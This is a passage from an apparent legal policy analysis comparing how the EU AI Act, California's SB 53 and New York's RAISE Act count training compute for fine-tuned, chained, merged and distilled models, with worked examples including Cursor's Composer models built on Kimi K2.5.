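The same change can meet one developer's published criteria but not another's. Suppose a developer doesn't change a model's weights but connects the model to a tool that lets it run programs on customers' computers. OpenAI and xAI both list riskier integrations as a reason to reassess a model. Google's test concerns the capabilities of later versions, so it might not apply. SB 53 itself could be read either way, because the weights are the same but the act defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based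 system", which might be broad enough to include connected tools.

### Case 3 under both laws

In the EU, case 3 barely changes the developer's legal status, because the developer already had every systemic-risk duty for model A. It has to update its documentation and reassess the risks. It doesn't appear to need to submit a second notification just because the total training compute has nearly doubled, since the duty to notify arose when the model met the 10^25 threshold.

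The legal effect is much bigger in California, because the reinforcement learning takes the model past 10^26 operations. The developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts that training, or during the original run if it already intended to go past the threshold. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys the new version.

That last duty depends on treating a model that has just crossed the threshold as a new frontier model, which is the most natural reading. A lawyer could argue that the new version isn't a "new" model, because it is an update of A, and isn't a modified version of "an existing frontier model" either, because A never was one. But that reading would let a developer avoid its first report by releasing a smaller version beforehand. So nobody needs to decide in case 3 whether the modification was substantial. That question arises only for the next version.

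### Four releases from one pre-training run

Suppose another large developer pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and releases four versions of it over a year.

| Release | Starting point | Compute added | Total under SB 53 | Transparency report in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chat version | the pre-trained model | 10^24 | 9.1×10^25 | no |
| 2: reasoning version | release 1 | 3×10^25 | 1.21×10^26 | yes, as a new frontier model |
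| 3: improved reasoning version | release 2 | 10^25 | 1.31×10^26 | yes, if new or substantially modified |
| 4: coding version | release 1 | 5×10^24 | 9.6×10^25 | no, if each version has its own total |

The Commission would regard all four as one model, with systemic risk from the start. Google's framework similarly treats versions as one model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The provider would keep one set of documentation, but companies that build on the model will need to know which details apply to the version they use.

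Under SB 53, it makes more sense to count each version separately. Each release's total includes the full 9×10^25 operations from pre-training, because all of that compute went into its weights. The four totals therefore add up to 4.39×10^26, although the developer used only 1.36×10^26 operations altogether. Only releases 2 and 3 are above the threshold.

Release 3 is the difficult case because it adds about 8% to the total compute of release 2, and that figure doesn't determine whether the modification is substantial. Under Google's test, that would depend on how much more capable the new version was and whether the gain cast doubt on the earlier safety case. Under a framework without a test, the developer would have to judge for itself, and outsiders couldn't predict the result. If the developer sold release 3 under a new name as its latest model, it would struggle to argue that the model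 was neither new nor substantially modified. Publishing a report anyway would be safer, and would take little extra work for a company that already writes system cards.

California's reporting rule does not apply to release 4, even though the same developer is selling two frontier models built from the same pre-training run. It is hard to say that release 4 "was trained using" the reinforcement learning behind release 2, because none of that training went into release 4. One could still argue that SB 53 sometimes treats several versions as a single model, so all 1.36×10^26 operations should be counted together.

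This leaves some room for avoidance. A developer could make ten separate versions from the pre-trained model, adding 9×10^24 operations to each. The developer would use 1.8×10^26 operations in total, but each version would count as only 9.9×10^25, so none would be a frontier model. A company competing to have the best model is unlikely to do this, because no version would benefit from the training of the others.

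Branching creates the reverse problem in Europe, though only near the threshold of 10^25 operations. If a provider pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and makes two separate versions, each with another 1.5×10^24, then each version took 9.5×10^24 operations, but all the work together took 1.1×10^25. Treating the versions as one model suggests using the larger figure, which would trigger the systemic-risk duties. But the cumulative count is meant to measure the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and neither version gained anything from the other's training, so the smaller figure fits better.

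## Several modifications in a row by different companies

In case 4, three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, build on model A in turn, and each adds 1.5×10^25 operations to the version it receives. Together they add 4.5×10^25 operations, three-quarters of what A's developer used. A single company that added that much would be a provider under the European Commission's one-third rule and would have every duty that applies to a systemic-risk model. When three companies split that training between them, there may be nobody responsible in Europe or in California.

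| Company | Total afterwards | Addition as a share of the version it started from | Addition as a share of model A | All additions so far as a share of model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 7.5×10^25 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Birch | 9×10^25 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Cedar | 1.05×10^26 | 17% | 25% | 75% |

### Case 4 in Europe and California

No company's own addition exceeds a third, so none of the three becomes a provider under the Commission's indicative test. Model A's developer is still its provider, but isn't the provider of the model Cedar releases. Nobody therefore has to assess Cedar's model, even though the changes since model A add up to more than two thirds. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that the original developer can't foresee the effects of changes above a third.

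The Commission could still apply the legal test and argue that Cedar had significantly changed the model. Cedar would answer that its own 17% changed little, and Ash and Birch could say much the same.

This assumes that the companies know how much compute went into model A. If they don't know and can't estimate it, the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^24 applies, and each company's addition is 4.5 times that. All three then become providers with systemic-risk duties. So the same chain produces three responsible companies or none, depending largely on whether A's developer published the model's training compute.

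California's SB 53 counts all the compute back to the original run, so Cedar's version is a frontier model and Ash's and Birch's are not. On the own-compute reading, none of the companies is a frontier developer, because A's developer used 6×10^25 operations and the other three used 1.5×10^25 each. On the inherited-compute reading, Cedar is a frontier developer and Ash and Birch are not, only because Cedar modified the model last. All three did the same amount of work.

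### Growth of a third at a time

Case 4 is a mild example. Suppose each company adds just under a third of everything that went into the version it starts from. Each step then multiplies the total by almost 4/3. If the base model took B operations, the total after n steps is close to

B × (4/3)^n

Total compute is then 1.8 times the original after two steps, 3.2 times after four and 9.99 times after eight. Starting from model A, the total passes 10^26 operations after two steps and reaches about 6×10^26 after eight, though none of the eight companies has added more than a third of the compute already used for the model it modified.

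Chains of modifications also widen the range of base models that can end up above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations without anyone owing the duties that apply there. With one modification, only a base model between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations could pass the threshold without the modifier becoming a provider. With eight, the base model could start at about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

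Everyday fine-tuning is far too small to cause this problem, even in long chains. A thousand modifications the size of case 1, at 10^22 operations each, would add only 17% to model A's training compute. The problem requires several very large training runs, each larger than the last. The eighth company in the chain above would use 2.5 times as much compute as the original developer did. Each company would also have to release its weights or sell them to the next one, and a company that has just spent that much on a model often has good reason to keep the weights to itself. Short chains of two or three big steps seem much more plausible than chains of eight.

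### Which model is "the original model"?

The calculation assumes that each company measures its work against the version it started from. The European Commission's guidelines compare a modification with "the original model" but don't define that phrase for a chain of modifications. It could mean the version the company started from or the first model in the chain.

Ordinary usage favours the latest version. The guidelines contrast the "modified" model with the "original" one, and for Birch the original is the model it received from Ash. The legal test also depends on how much a modification changes a model, which suggests comparing the model just before the change with the model just after it.

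Two arguments support treating the first model as the original. First, Ash never became a provider, so the only "original provider" in the chain is A's developer, and the original model is presumably the one that developer released. Second, the Commission justifies using a fraction by pointing to differences in model size. Model A has the same number of parameters after Cedar's work as before Ash's, so that justification gives no reason for the threshold to rise from 2×10^25 to 3.5×10^25.

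The choice makes no difference to Ash, Birch or Cedar, which are below a third either way. It would matter to a fourth company that added 2.5×10^25 operations to Cedar's version, because that is 24% of the compute used for Cedar's version but 42% of the compute used for model A. Measuring against the first model also makes total compute grow much more slowly. Each company can then add at most B/3, so eight companies reach 3.7 times the original, and a tenfold increase takes 27.

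Neither reading stops a chain, because both look at each company's work separately. Adding the companies' work together would stop it. Birch would then become a provider, because its work brings the total changes to 50% of model A. The count could reasonably restart from Birch's version, since Birch would have documented and assessed it. Cedar's 17% would then not make Cedar a provider. In the chain of eight, every second company would become a provider. But the guidelines tie a company's duties to "the modification", and that phrase is hard to read as including unrelated companies' work.

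### Repeated changes by one company or group

Suppose that Ash does all the work in case 4 itself and releases a new version after each of the three runs. The guidelines don't cover this either. Ash would have no duties if the runs counted as three separate modifications, but it would become a provider if they counted as one modification of 75%.

Adding Ash's three runs together is the better reading. The Commission's rule that an original provider's later versions are all one model doesn't formally apply to a modifier, but its logic does, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the threshold by splitting its training into three runs. The argument is strongest if Ash planned all three runs from the start, and weaker if it came back a year later with a different product in mind.

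California's wording works better here. Under the own-compute reading, the test is how much compute "the person has used" to train the model, with no reference to separate runs. If Ash used 4×10^25 operations on model A three times, it would have used 1.2×10^26 itself and would be a frontier developer.

SB 53 has no rule for combining the compute of affiliated companies that split the work between them. The EU's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a model that someone else develops on its behalf, which would cover a parent that hires its own subsidiary to do part of the training. They don't clearly cover two subsidiaries of the same parent that each release a version under their own name.

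### Merged models

A merged model combines the weights of at least two models, so it has more than one training history. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train all the combined weights counts towards the merged model's cumulative total.

Adding up the compute used to train merged models can overstate how capable the result is. Suppose someone averages the weights of two unrelated models that each took 6×10^24 operations to train. The merged model's total is 1.2×10^25, which is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. But averaging doesn't make it twice as capable as the originals. The person who merged them could use test results to contest the presumption.

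It's also unclear whether that person is a provider at all. If only the averaging counts as the modification, its compute is practically 0% of either parent's. If the compute used to train the second parent counts too, the figure is 100% of the first parent's. The guidelines' annex defines the training compute of a model, not of a modification, so it doesn't settle which figure applies. The low figure seems closer to what the Commission intended, since the Commission describes the threshold in terms of the compute and data that the modifier uses.

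Parent models often share an ancestor, which creates a risk of double counting. Suppose Ash and Birch each start from model A and add 1.5×10^25 operations, and Cedar then averages their two versions. Adding the two versions' totals gives 1.5×10^26, but this counts A's original training twice. Counting each operation once gives 9×10^25, which is below California's threshold. Counting once is sensible, and in this case it also fits SB 53's reference to a single "original training run". But Cedar can do this only if it knows that both versions descend from model A.

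### Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, is a real example to which these calculations apply. Moonshot has also confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The statement adds that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial partnership.

Moonshot published enough information to estimate the base model's compute. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens, then continued training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, and roughly 0.7 trillion more to extend the length of input it can handle. The formula gives 6 × (3.2×10^10) × (3.07×10^13), or about 5.9×10^24 operations. This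 leaves out reinforcement learning, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor then continued pre-training the model on data that was mostly code. Next it used reinforcement learning on software tasks, updating all of the model's parameters. Lee Robinson wrote, in a post that Dataconomy reproduces, that the base model accounted for a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model". If he is right, the total was about 2.4×10^25 operations, and Cursor contributed 1.8×10^25 of them.

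In May, Cursor released a second model, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85% this time, which implies a total of about 3.9×10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Cursor's share | Estimated total | Above 10^25 (EU, systemic risk)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
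|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 5.9×10^24 | no | no |
| Composer 2 | about 75% | 2.4×10^25 | yes | no |
| Composer 2.5 | about 85% | 3.9×10^25 | yes | no |

For Composer 2.5, Cursor used about 17 times as much compute as the EU's one-third threshold, up from nine times for Composer 2. If both models are on the EU market and count as general-purpose, Cursor is the provider of both. Both are also above 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that they have systemic risk, although the base model probably wasn't above that level. This conclusion is fairly robust to errors in the estimate. For example, Composer 2 would still be at 1.2×10^25 FLOP if all of Kimi K2's earlier training were left out.

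None of the three is a frontier model under California or New York law, so the dispute about whose compute counts does not arise.

Cursor's work is therefore one very large modification rather than a series of small ones like case 4, but it shows how much the number of companies matters. Composer 2 took about four times as much compute as its base. Five companies in a row, each raising the total compute by just under a third, would together produce at least as large an increase, and none of them would be a provider under the Commission's indicative test.

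The next model may be simpler to classify. Cursor is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that means about 3.9×10^26 operations, well above California's threshold of 10^26. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company, so SpaceX's revenue now counts when California decides whether Cursor is a large developer. The lack of a rule on affiliates' compute would hardly help the developers avoid the threshold, because at least four companies would have to share the training for each to stay below it.

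### Finding out what went into a model

Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Users discovered the connection from a model name in a web address, according to a post in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss", according to Dataconomy. Outsiders learned the model's origin partly by luck, even though Composer 2 was a widely used product from a well-known company.

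Records for less prominent models are patchy. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share open-weight models, let uploaders name the base model but rely heavily on them to do so accurately. Even an accurate name doesn't show how much compute was used, so anyone tracing a chain of modifications has to find that figure for every earlier version, including versions that their makers may have deleted or never published.

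California's regulators have the same difficulty as modifiers here, as Curl points out about Alibaba's undisclosed figure for Qwen.

When developers do publish some details, outsiders can still get the estimate badly wrong. Kimi K2.5 illustrates several ways of doing so:

- The formula in the Commission's annex uses the total number of parameters. The Commission presents it as an approximation for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Anyone who applied it to Kimi K2.5 would get 1.9×10^26 operations, more than 30 times too many, and would conclude that an ordinary model was above the American threshold.
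- Someone who counted only the newer training and missed the 15 trillion tokens behind Kimi K2 would get about half the right figure.
- Cursor did parts of its training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. An estimate from chip-hours could be too low by a large factor if it assumed the chips' slower 16-bit speed.
- Fireworks AI ran the model to generate the attempts for Cursor's reinforcement learning. A count based only on the computers Cursor used for training would leave that work out.

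Reports can also change a figure's meaning. Robinson referred to a quarter of all the compute, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) described the figure as roughly a quarter of the pre-training. If so, Cursor's reinforcement learning would add to the total, making it higher than 2.4×10^25.

An outside figure for Composer 2.5 comes from elie (2026), whose short post on X, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, equated its training budget with training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens. That would be 6.7×10^25 operations, 1.7 times the figure implied by Cursor's 85%. The post is weak evidence, but the gap isn't much larger than the average factor of 1.4 that Erben and colleagues found between the two standard methods.

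In a chain, missing information affects the two legal tests in opposite ways. Suppose Cedar knows that model A took 6×10^25 operations but has never heard from Ash or Birch. In the EU, Cedar would calculate a threshold of 2×10^25 instead of 3×10^25, which would make it more cautious. In California, Cedar would add its own work to model A's, get 7.5×10^25, and conclude that its model was well below 10^26, when the true total is 1.05×10^26.

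### Possible repairs

A rule against splitting would be the easiest to introduce. It would count successive changes as a single modification if they were made by one company and its affiliates, or by separate companies following a common plan. SB 53 already combines affiliates' revenue, and New York's definition of a person includes groups "acting in concert", so drafters could borrow existing language. Companies would need only their own records and those of their partners. The rule would have to specify when the count restarts, or else a company that lightly retrained a model every month would eventually pass the one-third threshold. The rule wouldn't change the result in case 4, because Ash, Birch and Cedar have no common plan.

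When the companies modifying a model have no connection to each other, regulators would first need them to pass on compute figures with the model. Each company that released a version could state how much compute it had inherited and how much it had added. This would take little extra work, since anybody planning a large training run has to estimate its compute anyway. But under the current EU rules, Ash isn't a provider and doesn't have to document anything for anyone. Regulators would have to extend the duty to companies that the Commission deliberately left out, perhaps with an exemption for small additions. Some developers will also want to keep their compute secret from competitors, though publishing a range might be enough for most purposes.

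Licences are another way to pass information along. The forum post about Composer 2 quotes a clause in Kimi's licence that requires companies to prominently display the model's name if their product, including one based on a derivative, has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A similar clause could require companies to pass on compute figures, even where no AI law applies. But normally only the licensor could enforce it. A developer that added such a clause might also lose the AI Act's open-source exemption, because the Commission accepts conditions such as crediting the author but few others.

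With reliable compute figures, lawmakers could add up the compute used along the whole chain of modifications. California already does this for models, and the inherited-compute reading would extend it to developers. In Europe, the Commission could add up the compute used for all changes since the last version that had a provider, then compare the total with a third of that version's compute.

The main objection is that this can put heavy duties on a company that did very little. If Ash added 1.9×10^25 operations to model A, its addition would be just below a third of A's compute. Birch could then become the provider of a systemic-risk model by adding 2×10^24, about 3% of A's compute. Requiring a minimum contribution would prevent this. The AI Office's discarded draft of April 2025 had a fixed threshold of about 3×10^24 operations for modifiers of systemic-risk models, which could serve as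 the minimum. Companies could still keep their additions just below it, but it would take seven companies to add a third of model A's compute.

The Commission could adopt the rules on splitting and adding up by revising its guidelines, but a disclosure duty for companies that aren't providers would probably require amending the AI Act. In California, all three changes would need new legislation. The Department of Technology can propose changes to the definitions from 2027, and Inside Global Tech notes that its recommendations should reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". A common standard for counting compute across a chain of developers would therefore be useful to the department, particularly if the Commission adopted it first.

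## Distillation and New York's deleted clause

A distilled student model needn't contain any of its teacher's weights, so it isn't obvious that the teacher's training should count as part of the student's training history. The first version of New York's RAISE Act treated some distilled models as frontier models anyway, but the state repealed that clause in March 2026.

### One student, three totals

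Suppose a company trains a student model with 5×10^24 operations, which is enough to train 40 billion active parameters on about 21 trillion tokens. Most of the text comes from the web, but model T generated 1 trillion tokens of it. Generating those tokens took 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2×10^24 operations, at two operations per token for each of T's 1 trillion active parameters.

| What goes into the total | Operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
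|---|---|---|---|
| the student's own training | 5×10^24 | no | no |
| plus T's writing | 7×10^24 | no | no |
| plus T's training | about 2.1×10^26 | yes | yes |

T used about eight times as many operations to write each token as the student used to learn from it. Even so, adding the operations T used for writing doesn't move the student past either threshold, but adding those used to train T multiplies the total by 30. The student's legal status therefore depends almost entirely on whether T's training counts toward the student's total.

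The argument for counting T's training compute toward the student's total is that the student couldn't have learned from T if nobody had trained T. If T taught a thousand students, the full 2×10^26 would count toward each one, but SB 53 already counts T's whole total toward every fine-tuned copy of T. A stronger objection is that a fine-tuned copy starts with everything T learned, while a student gets only what appears in T's answers, which may be a lot or very little.

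### The clause New York passed in 2025

New York's legislators avoided the addition. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if someone produced it "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

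Each part of this limited the clause:

- **The teacher.** It had to be a frontier model in the ordinary way. Model T qualifies, but model A doesn't, because it took only 6×10^25 operations. A student of T couldn't serve as the teacher either, so a company that distilled a second student from the first would have escaped, however good both were.
- **The technique.** It had to be supervised learning, which covers training on T's answers. If T only scored the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, the clause probably didn't apply.
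- **The sizes.** The teacher had to be "larger" and the student "smaller". The act didn't say whether to compare total or active parameters, and outsiders usually don't know either figure for a closed model.
- **The abilities.** The act set no test for "similar or equivalent". A student might match T at mathematics and be far worse at languages, and the text gave no way to decide whether that was similar enough.

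For the $5 million test, "compute cost" meant only the cost of the final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training began. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate the student needs about 2.8 million chip-hours, so its compute cost passes $5 million if a chip-hour costs more than $1.78. A fairly small change in cloud prices could have decided whether the student passed that threshold.

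The cost of generating T's text wouldn't have counted towards the $5 million, because that work wasn't part of the student's training run. But at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the trillion tokens would cost $10 million, which is more than the student's own training would cost at $2 per chip-hour.

The phrase "final training run" also gave companies a possible way to avoid the clause. A company could train the student on web text first and on T's text in a separate last stage, which would take only 2.4×10^23 operations and cost about $270,000 at $2 an hour. The clause would not have covered the model if "final" meant the last stage, but would have if it meant the whole successful run as opposed to earlier trials. The second reading seems closer to what legislators wanted.

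The table applies the clause to several student models, at a computing cost of $2 per chip-hour. Their abilities are assumed to be similar to the teacher's except where noted.

| Student | Frontier model under the 2025 text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| taught by T, 5×10^24 operations | yes | costs about $5.6 million |
| the same, but much weaker than T | no | abilities not similar |
| taught by model A, 5×10^24 | no | A is below 10^26 |
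| taught by the first student, 5×10^24 | no | its teacher isn't an ordinary frontier model |
| taught by T, 10^22 operations | no | costs about $11,000 |
| taught by T and as large as T, 5×10^25 | no | not smaller |

### Who would have had duties

A frontier model had legal consequences only if its maker was a "large developer", meaning one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The company in the worked example has spent $5.6 million, so it would have had no obligations under the 2025 text, even though its student would have been a frontier model.

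Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, discussed an earlier draft in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The RAISE Act*. He said a company could become a large developer by training one ordinary frontier model for $100 million, 20 distilled models for $5 million each, or some mixture. A newcomer with only one distilled model would have had to spend the whole $100 million on it. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 9×10^25 operations, so the model would have been close to the ordinary compute threshold anyway.

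This fits poorly with Bores's stated purpose. He said the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, and that he wanted the law to apply to fast followers, especially those overseas, as well as to first movers. He accepted that the clause would miss DeepSeek's first well-known model, because he believed it was distilled from OpenAI's o1, which he thought had not reached 10^26 operations. He expected the clause to cover a later model of the same kind. But the interviewer recalled that DeepSeek had put the cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. At that price, the law would not have applied to a company until it had made 17 such models, all distilled from ordinary frontier models.

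The clause would have mattered much more to companies that were already large developers, which routinely distil their best models into smaller, cheaper ones. For example, Google's Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Before releasing a distilled model that met the clause, a large developer would have needed a written safety protocol covering it and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It couldn't have released the model if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

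Even there, the clause might have applied to few models at first. The blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many distilled models had cost over $5 million. It estimated that the number was probably zero, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception, and predicted that about six companies besides the leading developers would pass that mark by 2029. A chatbot's guess from mid-2025 is weak evidence, but better figures are hard to find because developers don't publish these costs.

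In the version of the bill that the New York State Senate first printed, the $5 million floor was in the definition of a large developer rather than the distillation clause, so a distilled model could count as a frontier model however little it cost to make. A company like OpenAI would have needed a safety protocol even for an intern's distillation experiment if it released the result. A reader commenting on Zvi's post gave the example of a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and whose intern then distilled a big open-weight model for a few hundred dollars. That example doesn't quite work, because only spending on frontier models counted towards the $100 million.

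### How the clause disappeared

The Legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. Legislators then won back some of their own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the distillation clause.

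The amending bill from the New York State Senate repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. Cooley confirms that the amendment removed the "knowledge distillation prong" along with the $100 million cost test.

The public explanations are general. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote the governor's objection in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". She could have meant the undefined phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the quoted passage doesn't mention distillation. City & State reports that the sponsors also lost the test based on compute spending, which would have covered companies with little revenue, including Chinese ones, but it gives no separate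 reason for dropping distillation.

The clause was probably deleted because California's text didn't have one. Hochul wanted the two states' laws to match, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) cites reports that she threatened a veto if they didn't. The clause could therefore have been removed without anyone winning an argument about distillation.

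The deleted clause may have been in force for about a week. The 2025 act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, around 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement eight days later.

Some legal summaries still describe the old clause, which can mislead readers. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, combines the new $500 million revenue test with the old rule on distillation, a combination that was never law. A January 2026 summary in the National Law Review makes the same mistake while discussing the agreed amendments. An alert on JD Supra correctly describes the clause as part of the act Hochul signed in December, but that text is now out of date. MultiState correctly reported in January that the final version leaves distilled models out.

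### What SB 53 and the amended New York law count

SB 53 never mentions distillation. Three of its phrases could conceivably bring in the teacher's training, and none does so convincingly.

The phrase "a preceding foundation model" concerns changes that a developer applies to that model. T did come before the student, but the student's developer makes no changes to T. "The original training run" doesn't bring in T's compute either, because the student has its own original run. The remaining argument for counting T's compute is that "shall include" is open-ended and the student "was trained using" that compute indirectly. If indirect use were enough, it would be hard to say where to stop counting, because the web text in the student's training data contains answers from many other models, and the engineers probably used AI to write the training code.

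On the natural reading, the student's total in California is therefore 5×10^24 operations, or 7×10^24 if T's writing counts as computing "for" the original run. Whether it counts hardly matters at this scale, because T would have to write 47.5 trillion tokens, more than twice the student's entire training set, to take the student past 10^26.

The result changes if the student starts from an existing model's weights. A company that fine-tunes model A on T's answers has to count A's 6×10^25 operations, because A is the model it modified, but not T's training. Even if a court added T's training to a student's total, on the own-compute reading the student's developer would not be a frontier developer, because it never used those operations itself.

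If T's developer makes the student, the company is already a frontier developer because of T. But the student's own total is 5×10^24, so it is probably not a "new frontier model", and the company can then release it without a transparency report. The state could argue that the student is "a substantially modified version" of T, particularly if the company sells both under one name. That description would fit poorly, because the student has different weights and a twenty-fifth as many active parameters.

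New York's amended law uses the same words, but the case against counting T is stronger there. New York repealed an express clause on distillation, so a court would be reluctant to read it back into the law. Merely using another developer's model doesn't make a company a frontier developer, and Davis Wright Tremaine says this includes use through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to a hosted model). A distiller also trains a model, but the firm's advice doesn't suggest that paying for T's answers makes T's training the customer's own.

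### Synthetic data in the EU's count

The EU's rules are much more explicit. Recital 111 of the AI Act says that the cumulative compute behind a model includes the computation for activities meant to improve its capabilities before deployment, and it lists "synthetic data generation" alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines turns this into three rules:

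- If the synthetic data isn't publicly accessible, the provider counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it later threw away.
- If the data is publicly accessible, the provider needn't count them, because nobody may be able to tell such text from other public text.
- The provider needn't count the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation.

Under the annex, the compute used to generate T's trillion tokens counts toward the student's total no matter who owns T. The total is therefore 7×10^24 even if the student's developer bought the tokens from a competitor. It would be 5×10^24 if someone had published the same tokens as an open dataset. The compute used to train T is excluded in both cases.

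Discarded samples can add more to the student's compute total than the ones it learns from. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10 and counts all 100. Suppose the student's developer keeps one in three of T's answers. T then has to generate 3 trillion tokens to supply the 1 trillion the student trains on. That takes 6×10^24 operations and brings the student's total to 1.1×10^25, which is above the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The student exceeds that threshold whenever its developer keeps less than 40% of what T generates.

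A provider close to the threshold could stay below it by publishing the dataset, though the teacher's terms of service may forbid that. It could also describe some of the discarded text as a failed experiment, because the annex exempts experiments in data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded". The difference between a failed experiment and a rejected sample isn't always obvious.

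Distillation from probabilities can add far more compute. If T supplied its probabilities for every token in the student's 21-trillion-token training set, the forward passes would take about 4.2×10^25 operations, eight times as many as the student's own training. The annex doesn't discuss this directly, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It exempts only the parent's training, so the compute used to run the parent should count.

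A customer that buys T's answers doesn't know how many active parameters T has, so it can't calculate the operations in T's forward passes. If it guesses 500 billion parameters, the unfiltered trillion tokens add 10^24 operations instead of 2×10^24. If the customer keeps one answer in three, the same guess gives a total of 8×10^24, and the student appears to be below the threshold when it is above it.

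The exemption for parent models does not apply when a student inherits some of its parent's weights, because the Commission counts the training behind any inherited weights. Some developers make such students by cutting parts out of a large model and then using the original to retrain what is left. T's full 2×10^26 would count toward a student made this way, but not toward an equally capable student that started from scratch.

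The one-third rule doesn't apply to outsiders who distil T into a new model, because they haven't modified T. They are providers of their own model, with the ordinary duties once it passes 10^23 operations and is general-purpose. The guidelines are less clear when T's own developer makes the student. The Commission treats a provider's later development as part of the same model, so the student might share T's classification. But if the student had a large pre-training run of its own, it seems to count as a separate model, and its 7×10^24 operations would then leave it below the systemic-risk threshold.

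| Rule | What counts | Total for the student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York from 2027 | the student's training, arguably T's writing | 5×10^24 or 7×10^24 | not a frontier model |
| EU, if T's text is private | the student's training and T's writing | 7×10^24 | ordinary general-purpose model |
| EU, if T's text is public | the student's training | 5×10^24 | ordinary general-purpose model |
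| New York, 2025 text | no total; cost, size and abilities | about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour | frontier model, if its abilities are similar to T's |

### What distillation has achieved

DeepSeek reported the best-known distillation experiment in January 2025, in its technical report on R1, a reasoning model. It fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen base with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher model, it solved only 47%.

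Assuming the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took the Qwen student about 8×10^20 operations, less than a four-thousandth of the roughly 3.5×10^24 used to train the base model. The student still came within eight points of its teacher on AIME. That test has only 30 problems a year and covers a narrow skill, so the result doesn't show that the student matched R1 in general.

Counting the teacher's compute wouldn't have put the most famous distilled models of 2025 over any upper threshold. R1, the teacher, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained its base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations before post-training. Adding all of R1's training to all of the Qwen student's gives a total somewhat below 10^25.

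Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, compared reinforcement learning with distillation as ways to improve an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a larger teacher model's answers. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and raised the model's score on AIME 2024 to 67.6%. Distillation, in which the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth of the computing. These figures presumably leave out the computing used to train the teacher, and the laws differ on how to treat that computing.

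Both reports come from developers describing their own models, and both students started from capable pre-trained models. They are good evidence that a teacher can cheaply pass on a skill to a student that is nearly ready for it, but much weaker evidence about building a frontier model from scratch. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April 2026 that distillation works only as part of a larger training process and can't be used to steal a whole model. In her view, it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages. She also said that public information doesn't show how much it has helped Chinese companies, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up.

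### Copying through APIs

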